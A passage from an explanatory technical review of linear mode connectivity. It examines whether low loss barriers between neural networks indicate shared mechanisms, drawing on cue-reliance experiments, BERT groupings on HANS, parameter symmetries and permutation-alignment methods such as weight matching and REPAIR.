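| Method | Without cue | With cue | Randomized cue | Randomized image |
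|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| CBFT | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |
| CBFT without the barrier loss | 75.8 | 93.0 | 69.3 | 24.4 |
| CBFT without the invariance loss | 73.4 | 69.4 | 68.8 | 14.2 |

All five networks have similar accuracy on clean images. After ordinary fine-tuning at the medium rate, when the box stands for one class and the picture shows another, the network still predicts the box's class 83.4% of the time. After CBFT, this falls to about chance, and accuracy with a randomized cue rises from 23.6% to 73.4%.

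The comparison favors CBFT in one respect, because its barrier and invariance losses also use images with cues, while ordinary fine-tuning uses only the 2,500 clean images. CBFT worked less well on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset. With cues again in 60% of the training images, its accuracy was 42.7% on images without the cue, 65.0% on images with it and 36.4% on images with a randomized cue, so the network still relied on the cue to some extent.

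The barrier loss matters more on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, removing either the barrier loss or the invariance loss lowers randomized-cue accuracy by between four and five points. But without the barrier loss, the network is much more accurate with the cue (93.0%) than without it (75.8%), so it still relies on the cue. Without the invariance loss, the cue gives no such advantage. On CIFAR-100, removing the barrier loss lowers randomized-cue accuracy from 36.4% to 17.5%, while removing the invariance loss leaves it almost unchanged at 36.5%.

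The version without the invariance loss comes closest to testing the effect of a barrier alone, and its mechanism clearly changed. But the barrier loss samples points along the whole line between the two networks, including points at or near the new network itself. Those nearest the new network have the most influence on its weights because the gradient is proportional to the distance from θ_C. Training therefore directly discourages the new network from doing well on images with cues. That alone could break its reliance on the cue, with the barrier as a side effect. The barrier loss also doesn't account for permutations, so a copy of the cue network with its neurons permuted, which has exactly the same mechanism, could satisfy it.

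The ablation on Dominoes shows that a barrier doesn't determine what the new mechanism will be. With cues in 80% of the training images, the network trained without the invariance loss got 71.3% right without the garment picture and only 20.1% right with a matching one. It had stopped using the garment to identify the class, but the garment still strongly affected its predictions. Lubana and colleagues describe such networks as anti-correlated with the cue. If anti-correlation were the only effect, a random garment should do much less harm than a matching one, since it usually points to a wrong class. Accuracy with a random garment was 22.2%, nearly the same, which suggests that any garment disrupted the network. Some of the disruption may come from unfamiliar input, since a network trained from scratch on the 2,500 clean images also lost accuracy when a garment was present, falling from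 48.5% to 31%. The network trained with the invariance loss got 69.7% right with a matching garment.

### Language models that split into groups

The main weakness of the cue experiments is that the networks learned from different data. Juneja and colleagues avoided this by training all their models for a given task on the same examples. Every model started from the same published version of BERT, a language model Google had already trained on general text. Models for the same task differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the examples and usually also the starting weights of the final classification layer.

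In MNLI, a model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first. It can do well by using shortcuts, such as answering yes whenever the second sentence contains only words from the first. That shortcut fails on "The nurse thanked the driver" and "The driver thanked the nurse". HANS, a diagnostic test set by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, consists of sentence pairs on which such shortcuts give the wrong answer. In QQP, the model decides whether two questions are duplicates, and the diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, contains questions with their words rearranged. In CoLA, the model decides whether a sentence is grammatical, and the diagnostic sentences come from different linguistics papers than the training sentences.

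The team compared the five MNLI models that did best on the word-overlap part of HANS with the five that did worst. On ordinary MNLI examples, models within each group were well connected to each other, but there tended to be barriers between the two groups. To extend the comparison to all 100 models, the team needed a measure of distance between models, and found that the barrier was not sensitive enough to serve as one.

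They replaced it with the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any stretch of the line between two models:

CG(θ₁, θ₂) = sup over γ and β of barrier(γθ₁ + (1 − γ)θ₂, βθ₁ + (1 − β)θ₂)

where γ and β lie between 0 and 1 and mark the two ends of the stretch. Suppose the losses at five evenly spaced points on a line are 0.50, 0.20, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.50. The barrier is zero, because no point is above 0.50. But between the two dips the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.45 and falls again, so the convexity gap is 0.25. The two endpoints lead down to different low points, and the gap detects this while the barrier misses it. The gap can never be smaller than the barrier, because the whole line is one of the stretches.

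The researchers estimated the gap for each pair from the losses at steps of 0.1 along the line, using 512 random validation examples. They then used spectral clustering to split the models into two groups where the links between them were weakest, treating a small gap as a strong link. The table shows each group's average score on each task, with standard deviations in brackets. The scores, which all have a maximum of 1, are accuracy for MNLI and HANS, F1 for QQP and PAWS-QQP, and a correlation with the correct answers for CoLA.

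| Test set | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary | 0.844 (0.002) | 0.839 (0.002) |
| HANS, word overlap | 0.301 (0.110) | 0.096 (0.033) |
| QQP, ordinary | 0.879 (0.001) | 0.872 (0.002) |
| PAWS-QQP | 0.436 (0.005) | 0.424 (0.004) |
| CoLA, ordinary | 0.601 (0.017) | 0.600 (one model) |
| CoLA, diagnostic | 0.537 (0.015) | 0.576 (one model) |

Among the MNLI models, the 12 in the smaller group did much worse on the word-overlap part of HANS but tended to do better on another part, where the shortcut is to answer that the first sentence implies the second whenever the second is a grammatical phrase within the first. A model can use that shortcut only if it recognizes phrases. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the larger group uses syntax and the smaller one treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words.

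The barriers probably don't come from the order of the units. The methods of Ainsworth and colleagues, applied to the units in the attention heads, found no better alignment than the existing order. The groups also persisted during training. On QQP, models near the edge of the smaller group sometimes drifted toward the larger one, while models near the middle of either group moved closer to its center.

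### How far the groups match strategies

The groups differ in strategy on average, but models in the same group can also differ a good deal on HANS, so membership is a weaker guide to any individual model's strategy. The right answer to every word-overlap example in the table is no, so a coin flip would score 50%. The larger group did better, but it averaged only 30%, so it still relies heavily on the shortcut. The best model in the smaller group scored about 16%, which is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger group's average. If the larger group's scores were normally distributed, about one in ten of its models would do that badly.

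The groups also differ in ordinary test performance, so the smaller group might just contain worse models, which also do worse on diagnostic sets. In an appendix, Juneja and colleagues respond that every model in the smaller group is at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger group's average on word overlap, compared with only 1.0 on ordinary MNLI accuracy. However, the gap between the two groups' averages is larger on ordinary accuracy (2.5 standard deviations) than on word overlap (1.86). On QQP, ordinary performance separates the groups much more clearly than PAWS-QQP does (7 standard deviations against 2.4). Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the human-made diagnostic set may not capture the real difference between the QQP groups.

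The better argument is about phrases. Models that avoid the phrase shortcut tend to have lower ordinary accuracy, so ranking models from good to bad doesn't explain why the smaller group does better on phrases. A real difference in strategy is therefore plausible for MNLI. The CoLA result adds little because it depends on a single model out of 48, which did better than all the others on the diagnostic set.

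It is also unclear whether the barrier matters or only the distance between models. The correlation between a model's position relative to the groups and its word-overlap score was −0.49 when the groups came from the ordinary barrier. With the convexity gap, it was −0.65 using half the examples and stronger using all of them. But Euclidean distance between the weights, which requires no data, also produced groups that strongly predicted behavior. The researchers suggest that basins might force models apart and that the distance itself might be the main factor determining the strategy. The gap grew with distance at different rates within and between groups, so the two measures are not interchangeable, but this doesn't settle which one tracks mechanism.

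Two further experiments weaken the link. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but trained for longer before fine-tuning. Its fine-tuned versions had convexity gaps about as large as BERT's, but they formed no clear groups and did better than BERT's on word overlap. So gaps of this size don't always separate models into distinct strategies. In the other experiment, the team trained BERT's final layer alone before fine-tuning the whole network. This greatly reduced the gaps, and the two groups mostly disappeared, but the distribution of word-overlap scores shifted only slightly. If the models' behavior stayed about as varied, the barriers were not needed to produce that variety.

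Behavior also changed along linear paths that had no barrier. When Juneja and colleagues interpolated between two models that relied on word overlap, the ordinary loss had no barrier, but the loss on HANS was substantially lower between the endpoints than at them. The basin therefore contains networks with lower HANS loss than the ones SGD found. Accuracy on HANS did not consistently improve along with the loss, so part of the change may be in the interpolated models' confidence rather than their answers.

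Neither study looked for the pairs that could refute Conjecture 1. In the BERT experiments, that would mean taking all the pairs with a large gap and checking whether any make the same errors on every part of HANS. In the cue experiments, it would mean training many networks on the same images from separate starts, selecting those with the same invariances, and searching hard for permutations that remove the barriers between them. Both studies mostly selected networks that behave differently and found barriers, or grouped networks by their barriers and compared group averages. Group averages can differ even if there are many exceptions, and a single exception would refute the conjecture.

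### Later uses of the link

Direct replications of either study appear to be rare. Researchers have mostly cited the link or used it as a tool. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) reports both findings as background and derives new theoretical cases in which linear connectivity fails. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, describes linear mode connectivity as a standard tool for comparing training runs. It repeats the conjecture but warns that the absence of a barrier doesn't guarantee that two networks share a mechanism.

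Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of some training data, the forget set, from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, take stronger linear connectivity as a sign of greater mechanistic similarity. On this basis, they conclude that most approximate unlearning methods are mechanistically distinct from retraining without the forget set.

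Conjecture 1 is about whether a barrier exists, not whether a lower barrier means more similar mechanisms. A barrier could also appear between an unlearned model and a retrained model that work in the same way, because only the unlearned model starts from the finished original.

Their own results show that unlearning procedures affect barriers too. They measured the barrier between pairs of unlearned models as the rise above the worse endpoint. When both models had unlearned with curriculum learning, which changes the order of training examples, the largest barrier averaged 2.2 across the measures of forgetting, compared with 8.8 when only one had. The objective was the same in both cases, so the barrier reflected the training procedure as well as the objective.

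They also found that connected models can differ greatly in privacy leakage. For one unlearning method, the scores for forgetting and retained knowledge hardly changed along a path between two unlearned models, but a measure of privacy leakage swung between +100 and −100, the ends of its scale. Some models on the path would be much easier for an attacker to exploit than others.

*LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) compares language models that unlearned using the full forget set with models that used only a small part of it. The paper treats mode connectivity as evidence that the small part works as well as the full set. But it also finds, by fine-tuning the models afterwards, that unlearning with the small part may be easier to undo.

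## Same function, high barrier: rescaling, sign flips and rotations

Testing whether a shared mechanism implies a low barrier requires pairs of networks that work in the same way. Applying a parameter symmetry to a network produces such a pair without any training, and any barrier between the original and the copy comes from how the weights encode the function. The two-unit network and its swapped copy were one such pair, and putting the units back in order removed the barrier. In the pairs below, the units are already in matching order, so reordering them can't lower the barrier.

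### Rescaling a relu unit

The smallest case has one hidden unit:

f(x) = w₂·relu(w₁x)

Multiply w₁ by a positive number r and divide w₂ by r. Since relu(r·w₁x) = r·relu(w₁x), the r cancels and the copy computes the same function. Halfway between the two, the incoming weight is w₁(1 + r)/2 and the outgoing weight is w₂(1 + 1/r)/2, so the midpoint's output is

f(x)·(1 + r)(1 + 1/r)/4 = f(x)·(2 + r + 1/r)/4

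At r = 4, the midpoint's output is 1.5625 times the endpoints' output. Suppose the task is to return x, the inputs are positive with a mean square of 1, and both endpoints do the task perfectly. The mean squared error at the midpoint is then 0.5625², or about 0.32. Along the line, the output is too large by a fraction α(1 − α)(r − 1)²/r, which peaks at the midpoint, so the barrier is about 0.32.

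| r | Midpoint's output | Barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.008x | 0.00007 |
| 2 | 1.125x | 0.016 |
| 4 | 1.56x | 0.32 |
| 10 | 3.03x | 4.1 |
| 38.3 | 10.09x | 83 |

At r = 10, the midpoint has a higher loss on this task than a network that always outputs 0, whose loss is 1. Yet the endpoints share a mechanism in all five senses. They compute the same function, the same unit has the same role in both, and their hidden values differ only by a linear map, scaling by r.

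In a larger network, every hidden unit has its own positive factor λ. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives the general rule, in which inputs and outputs have λ = 1. The function stays the same if each weight is multiplied by the λ of the unit it feeds into, divided by the λ of the unit it comes from, and each bias (the constant a unit adds to its weighted sum) is multiplied by that unit's λ. A layer of 512 units can therefore be rescaled in 512 independent ways without changing the output.

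The rescaled copies of the one-unit network lie on a hyperbola, where the product w₁w₂ is constant. Moving along this curve never changes the output, but the straight line between two copies passes through weights whose product is too large. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* proves a related result for linear networks with invertible weight matrices and at least two hidden units per layer. A continuous path of zero loss joins any two zero-loss solutions if we may first reorder the units of one of them. Reordering may be needed because invertible matrices with positive determinants are disconnected from those with negative determinants, and swapping two units moves a matrix from one set to the other.

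### Why no cut-off works

In practice, researchers treat a barrier as zero when it falls below a cut-off, such as the 2% rise in error that Frankle and colleagues chose. Rescaling shows that no cut-off can make a low barrier equivalent to a shared mechanism.

Rescaling the network w₁ = w₂ = 1 by r = 1.2 twenty times in a row gives a chain of 21 networks that all compute the same function. The barrier between each pair of neighbors is about 0.00007. But the twenty steps together rescale by a factor of 1.2²⁰, or about 38.3, and the barrier between the first network and the last is about 83, more than a million times as high.

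Sharing a mechanism is transitive, but having a barrier below a cut-off is not. Each definition of a shared mechanism requires two things to be equal or, for representations, to be related by a linear map, and composing two linear maps gives another linear map. For any positive cut-off, one can choose r close enough to 1 that the barrier between neighboring networks is below it, then add steps until the barrier between the first and last networks is not.

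A cut-off of exactly zero fails too. Suppose the right answer is always 0, and the one-unit network has weights (w₁, w₂) of (1, 0), (0, 0) or (0, 1). All three versions output 0 for every input. The lines from (1, 0) to (0, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1) have no barrier. But the line from (1, 0) to (0, 1) has one, because its midpoint (½, ½) outputs x/4 for positive x.

Basins can also overlap. With a cut-off of 0.01, each network in the chain connects to those up to three steps away, so the first four networks form one basin and the second to the fifth form another. Treating each basin as one mechanism makes sense only if there are clear gaps between groups of networks.

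The networks in the chain have identical outputs, so they agree at any tolerance. The argument therefore holds even though any real study also needs a tolerance when it compares mechanisms, such as two points of accuracy on altered images, and equality within a tolerance is not transitive either.

Undoing the factor r turns each copy back into the original, so these barriers vanish once alignment includes rescaling. Whether low barriers are transitive among separately trained networks is an empirical question that the pairwise evidence of Sharma and colleagues doesn't settle. The alignment method may also matter. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by Ito, Yamada and Kumagai in which matching weights gave more transitive connections than tuning the alignment to lower the loss. Tuning may exploit the shape of the loss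 around one particular pair.

### Flipping the sign of a tanh unit

Some networks use tanh, an S-shaped function, in place of relu. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), flipping the signs of both the incoming and the outgoing weight of a unit leaves its contribution unchanged:

(−v)·tanh(−ux) = v·tanh(ux)

The average of u and −u is 0, and so is the average of v and −v, so the midpoint of a one-unit network and its flipped copy outputs 0 for every input. In a larger network, the midpoint lacks every unit whose signs were flipped.

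Each unit's sign can be flipped independently, so a layer of 512 tanh units has about 10^154 sign patterns in addition to its roughly 10^1166 orderings. Theus and colleagues list tanh among the functions that allow only reordering, which leaves out sign flips. An alignment method can handle these flips with little computation, for example by pairing units by the absolute correlation between their responses, then flipping one unit in each pair whose correlation is negative.

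### Rotations in attention and in adapters

Rotations become symmetries where two linear maps follow each other with nothing in between. Suppose part of a network computes W₂W₁x. As in the linear networks of Braun and colleagues, the weights W₂Rᵀ and RW₁ give the same product for any rotation R. With I as the identity matrix, the midpoint computes

¼·W₂(I + Rᵀ)(I + R)W₁ = ¼·W₂(2I + R + Rᵀ)W₁

For a rotation by an angle φ in two dimensions, R + Rᵀ equals 2cos φ·I, so the midpoint's output is the correct output multiplied by (1 + cos φ)/2. That factor is ¾ at 60 degrees, ½ at 90 degrees and 0 at 180 degrees. Rescaling makes the midpoint's signal too strong, but rotation makes it too weak, and this weakening is one source of the shrinkage that averaging often causes.

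Transformers have such pairs of maps in every attention head, the component that lets each token (a piece of text or a patch of an image) draw information from other tokens. A head multiplies the token vectors by matrices W_Q and W_K to get queries and keys, and scores each pair of tokens by the dot product of one token's query with the other's key. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head uses them to average the tokens' values, which come from a third matrix W_V. A fourth matrix W_O maps the result back to the size of the token vectors. The scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_QW_Kᵀ, and the output depends on W_V and W_O only through their product.

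Maurya, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment*, work out what happens when one averages the query and key matrices separately. For any invertible matrix R, the matrices W_QR and W_KR⁻ᵀ have the same product as W_Q and W_K, but the averaged matrices have the product

¼·W_Q(I + R)(I + R⁻¹)W_Kᵀ

If R only multiplies by a number c, the scores grow by a factor of (1 + c)(1 + 1/c)/4. This is the same factor as for the relu unit, and it has no upper limit.

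The softmax then turns changes in scores into changes in attention. If a head gives two tokens scores of 2 and 0, its attention weights are 88% and 12%. With c = 4, the midpoint's weights are 96% and 4%. In a head that works in two dimensions, the midpoint's weights are 73% and 27% if R is a rotation by 90 degrees, and 50% each if it is a rotation by 180 degrees.

Low-rank adapters have the same structure. They fine-tune a model by adding the product of two thin matrices to each frozen weight matrix and training only the thin ones. Two adapters can make exactly the same change to a model even if their thin matrices differ by a rotation.

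Maurya and colleagues avoid the problem by merging the products and then splitting the result into factors. Copies that differ only by R have equal products, so no barrier remains between them. The barrier between two networks therefore depends on how one writes them down, since the same pair can have a high barrier if one interpolates the factors and none if one interpolates the products. If the heads differ by more than R, though, the merged product may not fit in a head of the original width. The products of a head 64 numbers wide have at most 64 independent directions, but the average of two such products can have 128. One must then either discard some directions or make the merged head wider than the originals, and the method allows both.

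### Unequal weight lengths under normalization

A normalization layer brings a layer's values to a standard size, so multiplying all the weights directly before it by a positive constant doesn't change the network's output, even if no other layer changes. There is no barrier between the original network and a copy that differs only in such constants, because every weighted average of w and 9w is a positive multiple of w.

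The constants start to matter when the weights of two networks also point in different directions. If B's weights are nine times as long as A's in one layer and one-ninth as long in the next, the midpoint (α = ½) is nine parts B to one part A in the first layer and nine parts A to one part B in the second. It therefore joins a layer that is mostly B's to a layer that is mostly A's.

Two networks can store a number x along different directions and still have no barrier between them. Suppose each network has a two-unit hidden layer, with one weight vector that stores x and another that reads it out. The network divides both vectors by their lengths before using them, so its output is x times the cosine of the angle between them. Network A uses (1, 0) for both vectors and network B uses (0, 1) for both, so each returns x. On the straight line between their weights, the two vectors stay equal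 to each other, so every blend also returns x.

If we now triple B's storing weights and divide its reading weights by 3, B's function doesn't change. At the midpoint, the storing direction is (1, 3) and the reading direction is (1, ⅓), and the cosine between them is 0.6. The midpoint returns 0.6x, and the barrier is 0.16 if x has a mean square of 1.

The length of normalized weight vectors depends on training. The loss doesn't depend on this length, so the gradient is at right angles to the vector. Each plain gradient step therefore makes the vector longer, while weight decay makes it shorter. Two runs of the same recipe will probably end with similar lengths in corresponding layers, but runs with different learning rates may not. Lubana and colleagues varied the learning rate in their fine-tuning experiments, and ResNet-18 has normalization layers, so unequal lengths could explain part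 of the barrier that appeared at the large rate.

### Whether training reaches these copies

Lubana et al.'s conjecture allows for architectural symmetries, so none of these examples refutes it as worded. But Lubana et al. search only for permutations, arguing that training reaches permuted copies as easily as the originals and almost never reaches rescaled ones.

If we permute the units in a network's random initial weights and repeat the same training, we get the original solution with its units permuted. The two starting points are equally probable, so the two solutions are too.

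The one-unit network shows that the claim about rescaled copies is also well founded. Its loss L depends only on the product w₁w₂, so w₁·∂L/∂w₁ = w₂·∂L/∂w₂. Small gradient steps therefore change w₁² and w₂² by the same amount, and the difference w₁² − w₂² stays constant. If both weights start between 0 and 0.1, this difference can't exceed 0.01, so when the product reaches 1, w₁ must be within 0.3% of its balanced value of 1. Weight decay shrinks the difference further over time. Training with small steps from such weights would therefore never produce the two ends of the twenty-step chain.

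The reasoning about permutations gives a test for any other symmetry. A symmetry produces equally likely copies if it doesn't change the probability of the starting weights and transforming the weights before a training step gives the same result as transforming them after it.

Rotations pass this test under plain gradient descent. The probability of Gaussian starting weights depends only on the sum of their squares, which rotation preserves, and weight decay penalizes the same sum. The gradient at the rotated weights is the original gradient, rotated. Momentum, which accumulates past gradients, doesn't change this. So wherever two linear maps meet, gradient descent is as likely to find a rotated copy as the original, and the argument for aligning permutations applies equally to rotations. Lubana and colleagues' image classifiers have relu units between most layers, which rules out most rotations,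 so leaving rotations out probably did little harm in their experiments, but it would matter in a transformer.

Most transformers train with Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. On its first step, Adam moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by about the same amount. If the gradient for two weights is (1, 0), only the first weight moves. If the weights are rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (0.71, 0.71), so both weights move by that amount. This step is 41% longer than the original, and the two runs then drift apart.

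| Change of weights | Same probability under a Gaussian start | Same weight-decay penalty | Commutes with plain gradient steps | Commutes with Adam's steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering units | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sign flip (tanh) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation between linear maps | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rescaling | No | No | No | No |

For networks trained with Adam, the argument doesn't establish that rotated copies are equally likely. They aren't necessarily rare, though, because a random initialization has no preferred orientation and Adam may not impose one strongly enough to align separate runs. A tanh network is equally likely to end up with any sign pattern, whichever of these methods trains it, so aligning two tanh networks by permutation alone is a mistake.

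### What aligned transformers show

Ainsworth and colleagues suspected in 2022 that permutations were "a necessary piece, though not a complete picture", and proposed studying both scaling across layers and general linear relations between two networks' hidden values. Later work on transformers supports this suspicion, at least for rotations.

Every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to the residual stream, a running vector for each token. RMSNorm, a common normalization layer, divides this vector by its root mean square, which rotation doesn't change. Rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, therefore preserves the network's function. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and rescales each coordinate, so Theus and colleagues first move those steps into the neighboring matrices.

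The networks were small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two small GPT-2-style language models trained on text from books. Each network started from its own random weights and was trained with Adam. The table gives the loss barrier on test data under each kind of alignment.

| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
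| Matching activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights, with a rotation of the stream | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Fitted to the loss, stream only permuted | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Fitted to the loss, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The fitted versions start from the alignment that weight matching finds. They then repeatedly blend the two networks at a random α between 0.4 and 0.6, measure the blend's loss on training examples, and adjust the alignment to lower it. The CIFAR-10 barrier vanished after one or two passes through the data with this start, but a barrier remained after fifteen passes without it.

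The aligned network computes the same function as before, so fitting the alignment to the loss doesn't make the zero barrier spurious. But the fitting does weaken the case for a shared mechanism, because a rotation of a stream with 256 coordinates has 32,640 free angles, and the procedure chooses them to make the blend work.

Fitting isn't the whole explanation, because the permutation-only version also used the loss and still left a barrier. Results from weight matching, which uses no data, also suggest this. On CIFAR-10, matching with rotations lowered the barrier steadily over five rounds, while repeated matching with permutations brought no significant improvement.

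Theus and colleagues found that the rotations from weight matching turn the stream by angles spread evenly around the circle, and they take this as a sign that the rotations are largely arbitrary. This is weak evidence by itself, since a random reordering of 256 coordinates also has angles spread almost evenly. The barriers are better evidence that networks trained with Adam can differ by more than a reordering. Fitting the rotations to the loss then corrected them by less than 45 degrees. By the formula above, an error of 45 degrees still removes 15% of the midpoint network's signal between a layer that writes to the stream and one that reads from it, so small corrections may well account for the last part of the barrier.

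Aligning the inside of each attention head helps much less when the rest of the network stays unaligned. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, derived an exact formula for the rotation that brings two heads' factors closest together. They used it to merge two pretrained vision transformers and tested the result on CIFAR-10. Alignment raised the accuracy of the plain average from 7.6% to 10.2%, about the 10% expected from guessing. It raised the accuracy of the best other merging method from 32.1% to 32.5%.

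They also calculated the best rescaling factor for the query and key matrices. The factor was usually close to 1, and including it changed the accuracies by no more than 0.04 points. This fits Lubana and colleagues' claim that training doesn't reach badly unbalanced copies, although Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the networks they merge are usually close together already.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) starts from a theorem that, apart from degenerate weights, the only symmetries of a standard attention layer are the reordering of heads and an invertible matrix R for each of a head's two products, query-key and value-output. It then proves that rotary position encoding, which many current language models use, removes most of the freedom in the query-key matrix. This encoding marks a token's position by rotating pairs of coordinates in its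 query and key, so R must commute with those rotations. For a head 64 numbers wide, that reduces the free numbers in R from 4,096 to 64. The matrix for values and outputs can still be any invertible matrix.

The phrase "up to architectural symmetries" therefore covers different changes in each architecture. With rotary encoding, a general rotation of the query and key factors usually changes what the network computes, so the resulting barrier is not a counterexample to the claim that a low barrier is necessary.

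To measure how much attention symmetries contribute to barriers, Tran and colleagues gave the first attention layer of a trained transformer new random weights and retrained only that layer. Repeating this produced networks that differ only in that layer and share the orientation of the residual stream. They used six-layer networks with four heads on two image datasets and two text datasets. Matching the heads alone left between 62% and 91% of the original loss barrier. Also matching the factors inside each head with orthogonal matrices, which include rotations, left 10% to 16%, and allowing any matrix R the architecture permits left 7% to 12%. Orthogonal matrices thus accounted for most of the reduction, and allowing rescaling and other transformations removed only a few more points, as one would expect if training reaches rotated copies but not strongly rescaled ones.

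When they retrained the whole network from new random weights, they found low barriers only on small datasets. They found none on ImageNet or three large text collections, despite trying many head orders and random seeds. They suggest that the loss landscape of larger models may be too complex for linear connectivity. Alternatively, their search may have missed a low-barrier alignment, because it matches heads, the factors inside heads and feed-forward units but does not include the rotation of the residual stream that reduced Theus and colleagues' CIFAR barriers to zero.

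A failed search like this can't settle the question, as Tran and colleagues explain. To their knowledge, no one has a complete list of the symmetries that act across the layers of a deep network. Even with such a list, there is generally no way to certify that an alignment is the best one.

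## Barriers produced by averaging and by failed matching of units

When researchers report a barrier after alignment, the number belongs to one particular alignment, the one their search returned. Write π for a reordering of network B's units and π̂ for the reordering that the search found. Then

min over π of barrier(A, π(B)) ≤ barrier(A, π̂(B))

The "necessary" claim concerns the lowest barrier over all permutations of the units, but experiments measure the barrier only for the permutations they try, which gives an upper bound. A low measured barrier therefore shows that the lowest barrier is also low, but a high one leaves open whether some untried permutation would do better. Ainsworth and colleagues call the conjecture that a good permutation exists "essentially impossible to disprove" for networks of realistic width.

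Reported barriers between pairs of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 vary widely with the method used. Entezari and colleagues' search left a barrier of about 0.90, and a method by Singh and Jaggi left one of 16 percentage points of error. *REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) reduced the barrier to 1.5 points by correcting the interpolated network as well as aligning the units. Each study trained its own networks, but it is hard to believe that the networks' mechanisms differed by nearly as much as the barriers did.

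### Matching by activations and by weights

For each hidden layer, activation matching works as follows.

1. Run the same training examples through both networks and record every unit's activations (its output values).
2. Score each pair of units, one from A and one from B, by the correlation between their activations or by a similar measure.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score.
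4. Reorder B's units to match, together with their incoming and outgoing weights.

The third step finds the one-to-one pairing of units with the highest total correlation, which may not pair each unit with its most correlated partner. Suppose unit A1 has correlations of 0.9 with B1 and 0.8 with B2, while A2 has correlations of 0.7 with B1 and 0.1 with B2. Pairing A1 with B1 leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, but the other pairing gives 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. Fast algorithms find the best pairing exactly. The correlations in one layer don't depend on the order chosen in another, so a single pass through the network is enough.

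Weight matching instead looks for the reordering that brings B's weights as close as possible to A's. This is harder because the layers depend on one another. Whether two units in the second hidden layer have similar incoming weights depends on the order of the units in the first, which the search must also choose. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that this joint problem is NP-hard for more than two layers of weights and that, assuming P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the best.

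Their layer-by-layer algorithm starts from B's existing order and visits the hidden layers in random sequence. At each layer, it scores every pair of units by the similarity of their incoming weights plus the similarity of their outgoing weights, given the current order of the neighboring layers, and chooses the pairing with the highest total similarity. It always stops eventually, when further changes bring no improvement, but the result may be only locally best. In a handful of tests, it undid a known random shuffle in three or four passes, which is an easy case because each unit of a shuffled copy has an exact match.

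The number of matching passes greatly affects the barrier between separately trained networks. For two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, midpoint accuracy was about 7% after one pass and 51% after the search converged, so most of the barrier after one pass came from stopping the search too early.

Ainsworth and colleagues give a small example of how failed matching produces a barrier. Two networks both store the input x in two hidden units, with incoming weights of 1 and 1 + ε, which are almost equal. Network A outputs only the first unit, and network B only the second. A method that compares only incoming weights leaves the units in place because the two layers are identical, and the midpoint of the networks returns about x/2. A method that also compares outgoing weights swaps B's units, and the midpoint returns (1 + ε/2)x. The two networks do almost the same thing in the same way, so the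 barrier in the first case is an artifact of the matching.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar failure in trained networks. They repeatedly pruned and retrained two networks until most of the weights were gone, then tried to align them. Weight matching on the pruned networks failed to remove the barrier, but the permutation computed from the unpruned networks worked much better, so weight matching had failed to find a good permutation that existed. Weight matching also failed on networks from before about epoch 80 of training, although a permutation computed at the end of training aligned them. Activation matching was generally more reliable.

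Both methods optimize a stand-in for the barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues also searched directly for a permutation that lowers the loss at the midpoint. This gave the best results, but the improvement was fairly small and took much more computation.

### Why averaging weakens the signal

Even a perfect search would leave another source of barriers, because matched units are rarely identical. In the first layer of the midpoint network, a unit's value before the activation function is exactly the average of the two endpoint units' values. If both have variance V across the data and their correlation is c, the average has variance

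(V + V + 2cV)/4 = V·(1 + c)/2

Averaging two aligned units loses no variance if their correlation c is 1, and loses half the variance if c is 0. Jordan and colleagues report a typical correlation of about 0.4 between aligned units, which leaves 70% of the variance.

This loss of variance compounds across layers. If each layer kept 70% of the variance it received, ten layers would keep about 3%. The formula is exact only in the first layer, since later layers receive inputs that are already blended, but the measurements are consistent with compounding. In a 35-layer network trained on handwritten digits, the variance in the midpoint network fell almost to zero by the last layer. In VGG and ResNet-50 it fell more than tenfold. The late units of such a network barely change from one image to the next, so its outputs can't distinguish the images. Jordan and colleagues call this variance collapse,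 and they suspect that it explains why Entezari and colleagues found barriers rising steeply with depth.

### REPAIR and batch normalization

REPAIR restores the lost variance. It records the mean and standard deviation of each channel (a group of units that apply the same filter across an image) in both endpoints, then rescales and shifts the blend's corresponding channel so that its mean and standard deviation equal the mix of the endpoints' values. With c = 0.4 and equal variances, a first-layer channel at the midpoint must be multiplied by 1/√0.7, or about 1.2. The accurate version needs about 5,000 training examples and no labels, and the corrections can then be folded into the blend's weights.

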